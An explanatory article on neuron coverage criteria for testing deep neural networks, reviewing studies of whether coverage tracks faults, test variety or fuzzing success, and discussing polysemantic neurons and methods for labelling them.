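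Suppose the alarm network's training data included every possible disagreement, so that both neurons ranged from 0 to 2. With k = 4, each section is 0.5 wide. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach two of the four sections for each neuron, so coverage is 50%. One of the missing sections runs from 1.5 to 2, where the alarm should sound, so a tester trying to cover it would test the alarm.

With k = 3, however, disagreements of 0, 1 and 1.4 in each direction reach every section, and the alarm stays silent at 100% coverage. The tester must already know about the limit of 1.5 to know that three sections are too few. A very large k requires many tests, because each test reaches only one section per neuron. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through the image classifier VGG-19 with k = 10,000, so coverage could not have exceeded 50%, and it was 13.5%. Each unit they missed was a tiny section of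 one neuron's range, and no user could say what it stood for.

Units outside the training range are slightly easier to describe. If a test pushes a neuron above its highest value in training, the input is unusual in some respect. That might be a useful warning to a driver, though the driver would not know whether the cause was snow, glare or a dirty lens. A low score is also ambiguous, because some units are impossible to cover. In the alarm network, strong neuron activation coverage is stuck at 0% because the training data already spanned every possible value. Similarly, if a ReLU neuron was at zero for any training image, no test can push it lower.

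### Pairs and paths

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the avionics criterion that requires tests to isolate the effect of each condition on a decision. They treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the previous layer as the conditions. The coverage unit is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and covering it takes two tests. A neuron "changes sign" between the tests if the sum entering its ReLU is negative in only one of them.

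| Criterion | Earlier neuron | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Changes sign |
| Value-sign | Changes value, keeps its sign | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value | Changes value, keeps its sign | Changes value, keeps its sign |

In all four criteria, the other neurons in the earlier layer must keep their signs. The developer decides how large a change in value must be to count. Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to change by a factor of 2 in sign-value coverage and 5 in value-value coverage, and they admit that these choices were experimental. Coverage is the fraction of pairs that are covered. Sun and colleagues also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones, and Usman and colleagues used this option to apply the criteria to whole feature maps.

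Covering a pair does not necessarily show that one neuron can switch another, because the other neurons have to keep only their signs, not their values. Sun and colleagues illustrate sign-sign coverage on the toy network described earlier, using the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). Between these inputs, the first neuron falls from 0.4 to 0, while the second rises from 0 to 2 (0 counts as non-negative, so the second neuron's sign is unchanged). The later neuron weights them by 2 and −7, so its sum falls from 0.8 to −14. The first neuron accounts for 0.8 of this drop and the second for 14. If only the first had changed, the sum would have been 0 and its sign would have stayed the same, yet the first neuron's pair counts as covered. In the limiter's MC/DC test, by contrast, only the emergency button changed, so the button must have caused any change in the result.

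The strictest criterion that Sun and colleagues discuss uses as its unit the complete pattern of which ReLUs in the network are on and which are off. They liken it to path coverage, which requires tests to follow every possible route through a program. A network with 100 ReLU neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. Less demanding versions count shorter chains of neurons across layers, or only the neurons that contribute most to the answer.

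*NPC* (Xie, Li et al., 2022) uses a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y, to show what makes paths useful in ordinary software. The program has one path for when x is larger and one for when y is. The alarm network is nearly as simple, since its hidden neurons have only three possible patterns, which correspond to a higher first reading, a higher second reading and equal readings. These are good descriptions, but the tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) cover all three patterns without sounding the alarm. For large networks, we don't even have such descriptions. Xie and colleagues complain that it is unclear whether activating more neurons exercises any new decision logic.

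### The layer as the unit

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, reject the comparison between neurons and statements. A neuron below the threshold can still affect the answer, whereas a statement that did not run usually can't. Neurons in a layer also tend to rise and fall together. They therefore treat the layer as the smallest computing unit, and measure how widely its activations spread over the tests. Their criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), is:

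NLC(T) = Σₗ (1 / mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The first sum runs over the layers, and mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l. The covariance cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) measures how much the outputs of two neurons vary together, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. In the alarm tests, each hidden neuron outputs 0 in one test and 1 in the other, so its variance is 0.25. The covariance between the two neurons is −0.25. The absolute values of the four covariances add up to 1, and dividing by 2² gives an NLC of 0.25 for the hidden layer.

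That number is hard to use because NLC has no maximum, so it cannot be converted to a percentage. Yuan and colleagues call coverage values "hardly interpretable" and compare only which of two sets of tests scores higher. A tester who wants to know what remains untested learns only that the activations could spread further.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues deal with this by updating the value only when it rises, but then the same four tests give 62.5 if the smaller activations come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered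 NLC by up to 10.42%.

Kim and colleagues trace the difficulty to the absence of the "discrete, well-defined units" that statement and branch coverage count. Criteria with thresholds avoid these problems, because once a test has covered a neuron, no later test can undo that. But the thresholds divide continuous activations at points that nobody has shown to be meaningful. NLC avoids arbitrary thresholds, so it has no discrete units to mark as covered.

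### The same function with different coverage

Anyone can change a network's neuron coverage without changing what the network does. In the alarm network, multiply the weights into h₁ by 0.2 and its outgoing weight by 5:

h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)

y = 5h₁ + h₂

The two factors cancel, so y is unchanged for every input. But on the test (1, 0), h₁ is now 0.2 instead of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, h₁ no longer counts as covered, even though it supplies the whole output for that test.

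| Measure, for tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Four-section coverage | 50% | 50% |
| NLC of the hidden layer | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Some criteria give the same result after this change. A threshold of 0 does because 0.2 is still positive, and multisection coverage does because the range recorded in training shrinks along with the activation. Pei and colleagues had a partial remedy. Where layers had different ranges, they rescaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 for each input before applying the threshold. In the alarm network, this would cancel the effect of the change, because h₁ is the only active hidden neuron on its test and so always becomes 1. It would not help if the layer had a third neuron with an activation of 1 on both tests, because h₁ would then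 stay at 0.2.

Extra neurons can change coverage even with a threshold of 0. If someone adds two neurons that never fire, the tests still activate h₁ and h₂, but coverage drops from 100% to 50%. Now suppose the tester runs only (1, 0), which covers one of the two original neurons. Adding 18 neurons that always fire, with outgoing weights of 0, raises coverage from 50% to 95% (19 out of 20). The network behaves as it did before, and the tester still hasn't tried an input in which the second reading is higher.

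The example shows that a pass mark such as 95% has no fixed meaning, and that a customer can't compare two suppliers' networks by their coverage. It doesn't show that coverage figures for real networks are wrong, because training isn't designed to pad networks in this way.

### Rewriting a program changes its coverage too

Code coverage has the same weakness. The speed limiter with an emergency button can have a single decision:

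```
if speed > 90 and not emergency:
    throttle = 0
```

or two nested ones:

```
if speed > 90:
    if not emergency:
        throttle = 0
```

Both versions do the same thing. The two tests with the button off, at 60 and 100 km/h, reach 100% branch coverage on the first version but only 75% on the second, where they cover three of the four branches. A programmer can also raise statement coverage by adding lines that always run and do nothing.

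MC/DC also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. Take again the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", which needed four tests. If the programmer first stores the result of "a > 3 or b = 0" in a variable p, and then evaluates "p and c ≠ 4", three tests can satisfy MC/DC for both expressions:

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | p | c ≠ 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5, b = 1, c = 4 | True | False | True | False | False |
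| a = 0, b = 0, c = 5 | False | True | True | True | True |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 5 | False | False | False | True | False |

The first and third tests show that `a` can change `p`, but no test shows that `a` can change the final result. The score is 100% for the split version and lower for the original.

So it would be unfair to dismiss neuron coverage just because equivalent networks get different scores. Code coverage differs from neuron coverage in how much a tester can learn from the uncovered items. In the nested limiter, the missing branch is the one for a van above 90 km/h with the emergency button on. In the MC/DC example, no test has shown a > 3 making the result true. A tester can describe both gaps in terms of the requirement and decide whether they matter, however the programmer laid out the code. If a line is padding, a reviewer can read it and delete it.

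In the rescaled alarm network, the neuron missing from coverage is h₁, which never exceeded 0.5. Someone who knows the design can see that this is harmless. Pei and colleagues count 14,888 neurons in VGG-16, and any inactive one might respond to a rare hazard, have small weights by chance, or do nothing useful.

A branch written by a programmer usually reflects a decision that someone can name. Old or machine-generated programs can contain branches that nobody can explain, and a coverage report on them is about as unhelpful as one on a neural network. If researchers could link most neurons to something they could name, a list of the uncovered ones would be worth reading, even if the coverage percentage still depended on how the network was built.

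## Whether neuron coverage tells good tests from bad ones

If test sets with higher neuron coverage reliably exposed more faults, testers would have a reason to raise coverage even without knowing what any neuron does. Supporters have claimed that tests with higher coverage find more faults, that higher coverage reflects more varied tests, and that a tool can make better tests by trying to raise coverage. The evidence is poor for the first claim, fairly good for the second, and mixed for the third.

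Most of the experiments use adversarial examples as faults. These are inputs altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer. They are convenient because a program can produce thousands of them, but they are a narrow kind of fault. Kim and colleagues complain that research on coverage has hardly looked at other kinds, such as unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong or mistakes in the code that builds it.

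### Early doubts

Ma and colleagues supported their criteria by showing that coverage rose when they added adversarial examples to a set of ordinary tests, but coverage can rise simply because there are more tests. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With 5,000 ordinary digits, k-multisection coverage was 61.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial digits raised it to 65.9%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary digits instead raised it to 68.8%.

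In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues warned that coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading. They found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide into units, so one passing test in a unit gives little assurance about the other inputs that reach it. They suspected that earlier tools had found errors by searching for adversarial examples, not by raising coverage.

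Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised coverage to see what else changed. They added a term that rewards spreading activation evenly over a layer's neurons to two standard attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. The attacks fooled the networks on an average of 65% of images when the new term had zero weight, 53% at its lowest positive weight and 35% at its highest.

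Harel-Canada and colleagues also correlated coverage with the number of errors found, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the categories. They calculated 64 correlations for each, using eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Only two, one and three of these, respectively, were strongly positive, while far more were negative (33, 44 and 21). Changing only the threshold could reverse the result. For one digit-recognition network under one attack, the correlation with errors was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at 0.2. They warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

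Developers can also use failed tests to improve a network, by adding them to its training data. Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one that tested LeNet-5, found that networks did not steadily improve as the added tests covered more neurons. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They also altered training images at random, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept those that the network got wrong. They then retrained networks either on the images that raised coverage or on those that did not. The two groups of networks showed no statistically significant difference on any of 11 quality measures, so any benefit from raising coverage was too small for the experiment to detect.

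Yang and colleagues also found that attacks guided by gradients, which measure how the network's error changes with each pixel, exposed more failures than a coverage-driven tool, but the coverage-driven tool exposed different ones. Retraining a network against the gradient attacks did not fix those failures and tended to make the network worse on them. This is a good reason to run both kinds of tool, although the coverage-driven tool may find different failures because of how it alters images rather than because of coverage itself.

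In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020), Abrecht, Akila and colleagues at Bosch and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS asked whether high coverage could show that a self-driving car's test data were sufficient. They concluded from experiments in computer vision that the existing measures could not.

### Do errors raise coverage?

For each of ten pairs of network and dataset, Yan and colleagues assembled 500 test sets, each with 800 inputs to remove the effect of test set size. The share of inputs that made the network err varied between 0% and 70% across the sets. They calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of errors, which is 1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and near 0 if neither tendency dominates.

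For basic neuron coverage on six image classifiers, the correlation ranged from −0.64 to 0.40, depending on the network and the attack. The correlation was sometimes higher for two networks that steer a car, but not consistently. For one, it was 0.65 when the errors came from patches added to the images and −0.76 when they came from changes in lighting.

K-multisection coverage did worse. On LeNet-5 its correlation with errors was between −0.85 and −0.97, so a tester who picked the highest-scoring test set would usually have got one with few errors. Yan and colleagues explain that erroneous inputs tend to push neurons towards the ends of their ranges, so many of these inputs cover the same few sections and leave the rest uncovered.

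Surprise coverage, a different kind of measure, mostly tracked errors well, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 on LeNet-5. It measures how far each test's activations lie from those of the training data, then counts how much of the range of distances the tests reach. The tester has to choose the upper end of that range, and the correlation weakened as Yan and colleagues lowered it. Surprise coverage also counts sections of this range rather than parts of the network, so its success is not evidence that neurons are meaningful units.

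These experiments mostly used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far on transformer language models. The test included encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers that a classifier can use; decoders such as Llama-2, which generate text piece by piece; and encoder-decoders such as T5, which combine the two.

One experiment measured coverage on 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then again after adding either 5,000 altered copies that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. One task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. The harmless copies control for novelty, because both kinds of copy contain new text but only one kind causes the model to make errors.

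The table gives some of the results, in percentage points of added coverage.

| Criterion | Models | Added by harmless copies | Added by erroneous copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Decoders | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Encoders | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| K-multisection, 100 sections | Decoders | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Decoders | 21.6 | 22.1 |
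| Neuron boundary coverage | Encoder-decoders | 20.8 | 19.9 |

Averaged over all settings, the erroneous copies raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. (Ren and colleagues print both 0.28% and 0.32%, and the rounded values in their table give 0.23, but the conclusion is the same.) The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 settings where they could test it, so it is probably not just chance, but it is too small to use. If boundary coverage jumps by 20 points, a tester can conclude that the new texts are unlike the old ones, but not that the model got any of them wrong.

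In some settings, the original 5,000 texts covered almost every neuron. They activated all the neurons that the researchers counted in BERT at a threshold of 0.25, and 99.9% at 0.5. For T5, the figures were 99.1% and 97.0%. A safety assessor could therefore see near-perfect coverage even if nobody had tested the model on difficult inputs.

The models date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest has 7 billion parameters, so they were old and small when the paper appeared in 2026. Ren and colleagues saw similar patterns in models from 110 million to 7 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect the same of bigger models, but they did not test any larger ones.

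Kim and colleagues question the idea behind all these comparisons, that a test set with more failures deserves a higher score. A set of only freak cases might expose many faults while leaving ordinary driving untested, so its coverage should be low. They would rather judge criteria by whether the tests expose deliberately faulty networks. In a small trial, they used a tool that imitates developers' mistakes to make 101 faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and test images with adversarial changes too small to alter the original network's answers exposed 46. The difference is negligible, but the result shows that tests can be useful even if the current network passes them all.

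Code coverage is not a reliable guide to faults either. Yan and colleagues cite research on Java programs in which coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with test effectiveness once the number of tests was held constant. But a programmer can still read a branch that no test has taken and decide what to try next, which isn't possible with a neuron that no test has activated.

### Do varied tests raise coverage?

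Coverage works better as a measure of variety. Yan and colleagues kept each test set at 800 tests and half errors, but varied the share of the network's classes that the tests came from, from a tenth to all of them. For the six image classifiers, the correlation between basic neuron coverage and the number of classes was between 0.65 and 1. They calculated it from the median of 100 test sets at each level, which smooths out much of the variation between sets, so a single set's score is a rougher guide to its variety.

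Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons whose activation exceeds its highest value in training, does not share this strength. The correlation ranged from −0.95 to 0.83.

Variety may also explain why coverage sometimes rises with errors. When Yan and colleagues drew all the tests from a tenth of the classes, basic coverage rose with the share of errors, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.96. If all the tests are pictures of shirts, a shirt that the network mistakes for a bag will probably activate neurons that bags usually activate and the other shirts don't. Once the tests include real bags, the mistaken shirt adds little coverage. Consistent with this, the correlation weakened as they added classes.

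Ren and colleagues ran two experiments on whether coverage reflects the variety of a language model's test inputs. One compared 5,000 original texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a few of those texts, one set larger than the original and one the same size. A good measure should score the originals highest, the larger set of copies second and the smaller set last. Coverage produced this order in 26 of 33 settings on classification tasks and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. A random ranking would match it one time in six. For BERT at a threshold of 0.75, the three sets scored 83%, 75% and 66%. Most failures came from NLC, the measure based on covariance, or from thresholds so low that every set scored nearly 100%.

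The other experiment concerned balance across categories. It compared a set of 2,500 texts from one category, a set of 5,000 from the same category, and a set of 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage ranked the sets as expected in 30 of 33 settings, which is a good result on an easy task. The models had classified all of these texts correctly, so a tester could have separated the one-category sets from the two-category set without measuring coverage, by counting how many different answers the models gave.

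The experiment with altered copies is more interesting, because the number of different answers would not determine its result. But Yuan and colleagues, who invented NLC, supplied its expected ranking, and Kim and colleagues dispute it. They argue that copies that look alike to a person can produce varied activations in the network. To show this, they made sets of noisy copies, each from 100 photographs, and compared the spread of activations in each set with that of the full test set of 10,000 photographs. Their measure of difference is 0 if two spreads are identical.

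| How they chose the 100 photographs | Difference from the full test set |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.00006 |
| One from each of 100 clusters of similar activations | 0.00008 |
| All from one cluster | 0.0114 |

Noisy copies of 100 random photographs produced almost the same spread of activations as the full set, while the spread for copies from a single cluster was nearly 200 times further from the full set's. A tester cannot assume that copies are less varied without saying what sort of variety matters. However, the comparison uses averaged activations, which could hide the rare extreme values that boundary coverage counts. The 26 correct rankings still show agreement with one reasonable idea of variety, but not with an established fact.

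The best practical case for coverage is that it could help engineers choose data, even if they don't know what any neuron does. A carmaker's fleet may record millions of photographs, and people can label only some of them. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to pick a balanced selection when the labelling budget is small, or when there is too much text to train on all of it.

### Using coverage to make new tests

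Ren and colleagues also tried coverage as a guide for fuzzing, a way of testing software by altering inputs over and over until something fails. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided version worked as follows:

1. Take a text from the queue and make several altered copies.
2. If a copy makes the model give a wrong answer, save it as an error.
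3. If it doesn't, but it raises coverage, add it to the queue so that later rounds can alter it further.

| Guide | Errors among 10,000 new texts | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | – |
| Basic neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three together | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

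With all three criteria, the share of errors rose from 15.89% to 20.45%. That is an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors than random changes found. The abstract understates this as a slight increase of 4.56%, and the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the results. Basic neuron coverage alone found only 15 more errors, which could easily be due to chance.

On translation and summarisation, the researchers measured how far the altered inputs lowered BLEU, a score for how closely a model's output matches a reference text. Random changes lowered it by 7.1% and guided changes by 10.7%, but the guidance took more than two hours of computing.

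This is the most encouraging result for coverage as a guide, but it has two possible explanations other than coverage. The guided version can alter the same text repeatedly, whereas Ren and colleagues describe the random version as altering the original texts. Accumulated changes are more likely to cause errors, whatever the reason for keeping them. A fairer comparison would put randomly chosen copies back in the queue at the same rate. The random version could also have used the extra time to try more texts. At its usual rate of finding errors, it would have needed about 2,900 more texts to find the missing 456 errors, and the paper does not give the random version's running time.

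The result can be reconciled with that of Harel-Canada and colleagues, who found fewer errors when they increased coverage. Their attacks already used gradients to search for errors, and the added coverage term changed the direction of that search. Random changes have no direction, so even a weak guide can help. A tester who can calculate gradients has little reason to add coverage, except to look for different kinds of failure.

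### Repairing the measure

Some of these failures might be faults in particular formulas. NLC was meant to improve on measures based on neurons and thresholds, but its value can fall when a tester adds tests, can depend on the order of the tests, and has no maximum. Kim and colleagues argue that these faults disqualify it as a coverage measure, partly because testers could not use it to decide when to stop testing.

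Shuffling the order of the test images lowered the score by at most 4.2% on CIFAR-10, but by more than 7% for every network on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

In the language experiments, NLC fell in all 13 comparisons when Ren and colleagues added erroneous texts to their original sets. A team that found 5,000 new failures and added them to its tests would see its coverage go down, even though its tests had improved. Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to update the score only when it rises, but the corrected score was still lower in four of the 13 comparisons. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the order of the texts.

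NLC also sums its scores across layers, and Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network they tested. In a classifier, the last layer normally produces the class scores. If that is true of these networks, NLC mostly measures how much their outputs vary, which a tester could see without examining the neurons inside.

As a partial repair, they suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix. For a layer with two neurons, this is:

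determinant = var(h₁) · var(h₂) − cov(h₁, h₂)²

The determinant measures how much space the activations fill. In the alarm network from the previous section, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) gave each hidden neuron a variance of 0.25 and the pair a covariance of −0.25. The determinant is therefore 0.25 · 0.25 − 0.25² = 0, because two points lie on a line and enclose no area. A third test, (1, 1), leaves both neurons at zero and raises the determinant to about 0.04, because the three points form a triangle. The score is therefore higher when tests move neurons independently of one another.

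Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant can still fall when tests are added, has no maximum and takes longer to calculate. Networks with many inactive neurons pose a further problem. If one neuron gives the same output on every test, its variance and covariances are all zero, which makes the determinant zero for the whole layer, however much the other neurons' outputs vary.

Their simpler proposal is to report coverage separately for each layer, as tools for ordinary code do for each file or function. Testers could then concentrate on the layers they care about. However, two test sets may each have higher coverage on a different layer, so that neither is better overall. They also recommend comparing criteria on nested test sets, where each set contains the previous one, because the larger set indisputably tests at least as much.

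For language models, Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activation over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text before checking whether the neuron counts as covered. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 19, the average is 0.5, and the neuron misses a threshold of 0.75. They suggest measuring only selected tokens or layers, which could detect such brief, strong activations and save computing time. They also suggest counting the intermediate values that a transformer uses to determine which tokens should influence one another, though they left these values out of their own experiments. Nobody has yet shown that either change would separate errors from harmless noise.

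### Why coverage can track variety without describing behaviour

Neuron coverage can rank test sets by variety even if neurons are not meaningful units, because almost any collection of detectors will do this, including arbitrarily chosen ones.

Suppose a network looks for pedestrians, and let L and R be the brightness of the left and right halves of a photograph, from 0 to 10. (This example is invented.) Four of its neurons happen to be:

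n₁ = ReLU(L − R − 3)

n₂ = ReLU(R − L − 3)

n₃ = ReLU(L + R − 15)

n₄ = ReLU(5 − L − R)

A tester tries four photographs of an empty road:

| Photograph | L | R | Active neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on the left | 9 | 2 | n₁ |
| Low sun on the right | 1 | 8 | n₂ |
| Midday | 9 | 9 | n₃ |
| Night | 1 | 1 | n₄ |

Coverage of these neurons is 100% at a threshold of 0, although none of the photographs shows a pedestrian. Three nearly identical photographs with the sun on the left, such as (9, 2), (9, 3) and (8, 2), would activate only n₁ and score 25%. The score ranks the two sets correctly by variety, and it would do so even if the network had never been trained.

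Different inputs usually produce different activations, so a count of activations will tend to rise as the inputs become more varied, even if the neurons don't correspond to anything in the task. The score also depends on which differences the neurons respond to. These four neurons would respond to a change in the light but not to a child stepping into the road if the brightness stayed the same.

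The score could still help an engineer avoid near-duplicates when choosing photographs to label, but a safety assessor could not use it to check whether anyone had tested for children at dusk, because the neurons have no descriptions.

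## Whether a single neuron has a meaning

The clown example in *DeepXplore* relied on neurons with labels such as "Nose" and "Red". Real neurons come without labels, and calling one a "cat neuron" makes three claims about it at once:

1. It fires when a cat is present.
2. It stays quiet when no cat is present.
3. When it fires, it changes the network's output accordingly, for example by raising the score for "cat".

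Each claim can be true without the others. A neuron that fires on every photograph never misses a cat, but it also fires when there is no cat. A neuron that fires only on one particular Siamese never gives a false alarm, but it misses all other cats. A neuron could also fire on every cat and nothing else, yet have no effect on the rest of the network because all its outgoing weights are zero.

Researchers often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported all three. The usual evidence is the set of photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. If they all show cats, strong firing is associated with cats. But the neuron may still not respond to most cats, fire weakly at toasters, and have no effect on the network's answer.

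### Unrelated things in one neuron

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed one in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Because so many neurons behave like this, Anthropic researchers (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

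The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more things to represent than neurons stores each thing as a combination of neurons. Suppose a driving network has only two neurons, A and B, in which to record cyclists, cows and tunnels. (This example is invented.) It could use the following code:

| In the photograph | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 1 |
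| Tunnel | 1 | 1 |

Three neurons in the next layer can then recover the original features:

cyclist = ReLU(A − B)

cow = ReLU(B − A)

tunnel = ReLU(A + B − 1)

Each formula gives 1 for its own row of the table and 0 for the other two, so the code works as long as a photograph contains only one of the three things. A cyclist next to a cow sets both neurons to 1, and the network detects a tunnel and no cyclist. If cyclists and cows each appear in 1% of photographs, independently of each other, this happens once in 10,000 photographs. Training might well produce this code despite the error, because it lets the two neurons represent a third feature.

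Neuron A fires for both cyclists and tunnels, so only A and B together show which one is present. Counting activated neurons would also mislead a tester here, because one photograph of an empty tunnel activates both A and B. Larger networks could represent many more features per neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a very small network 400 features to represent with only 30 neurons.

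### Deleting neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind asked in 2018 whether networks depend most on the neurons that are easiest to label. They deleted neurons from trained image classifiers by fixing their activations, and measured how far accuracy fell. Neurons that responded mainly to one class, such as cats, mattered no more than neurons that responded to a confusing mixture of classes.

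A small drop in accuracy after deleting a neuron doesn't prove that the neuron does nothing, because other neurons may do the same job, and an average over all classes can hide a large drop on one class. In the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that deleting a single unit barely changed a classifier's overall accuracy but greatly reduced its accuracy on particular classes.

Morcos later warned against drawing conclusions about a network from its single neurons, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). He and Leavitt argue that pictures of what excites a neuron encourage people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. They don't object to using intuition, but they want researchers to turn it into hypotheses that an experiment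 could disprove.

One such experiment tested the assumption that a neuron's strongest activations represent its behaviour. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set one channel at a time to zero in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. They treated each channel as a neuron by averaging its feature map. For each of 50,000 photographs, they measured how much zeroing the channel changed the network's accuracy and loss. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each activated the channel.

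| Photographs that excite a channel most | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Strong activations matter more than weak ones, since the 10% of photographs that activate a neuron most strongly account for 30% of its effect. But a label fitted to the top 100 photographs leaves out more than 98% of the effect. That total includes many changes too small to alter the network's answer, because Oikarinen and Weng add up the sizes of all the changes regardless of direction.

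Channel 136, in the last group of layers, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activate it most would call it a snow neuron. A coverage tool with a low threshold would mark it as covered after a photograph of a dog, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the tests included snow.

### From single words to weighted sums

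Network Dissection, published by Bau, Zhou and colleagues in 2017, was the first widely used method for labelling neurons automatically. It requires photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as "lamp" or "grass". For each channel, the method marks the places where activation is in its top 0.5%, then calculates their overlap with each concept's pixels, using the same formula as for the overlap between modules. If a channel marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 100 pixels, and 50 pixels are in both groups, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The concept with the highest overlap becomes the channel's label. Bau and colleagues accepted labels with an overlap of just over 0.04, so a channel could be labelled "lamp" even if most of the pixels it marked showed other things.

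Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These can accurately describe a polysemantic neuron, as in "cat OR car". A user may still learn little from them. A tester could check whether a photograph contains water and no blue, but it's not obvious how detecting this would help a network recognise scenes.

Logical labels treat a neuron as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng instead predict its activation from a weighted sum:

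predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

Here P(concept) is the probability that the concept is in the photograph. Human labels or another model can supply this probability. For channel 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × P(snowmobile) + 2.60 × P(ski) + 1.97 × P(sled), and later terms can include the animals.

The best version of this method predicted activations that had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones in ResNet-50, on photographs not used for fitting, compared with 0.19 for the best older method. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced each real activation with the predicted one and measured how well this preserved the network's output. A score of 1 means the output was perfectly preserved, and 0 is the score for always predicting the neuron's average. Their method scored 0.07, and the older ones about 0.02. The labels therefore captured something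 about when neurons fire, but very little of the information in their activations that the network uses to produce its output.

### Checking a label

A high score for a label means little if a wrong label would have scored just as high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

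| Label | Share of firing images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that make the neuron fire | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing people the images that excite a neuron and asking whether the label fits measures only the first column. "Animal" gets a perfect score there, even though the neuron ignores half the animals. The score in the next column doesn't drop when the neuron also fires on things outside the label, so "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet". Only the overlap picks out the right label, because it falls both when the neuron misses examples and when it fires on something else.

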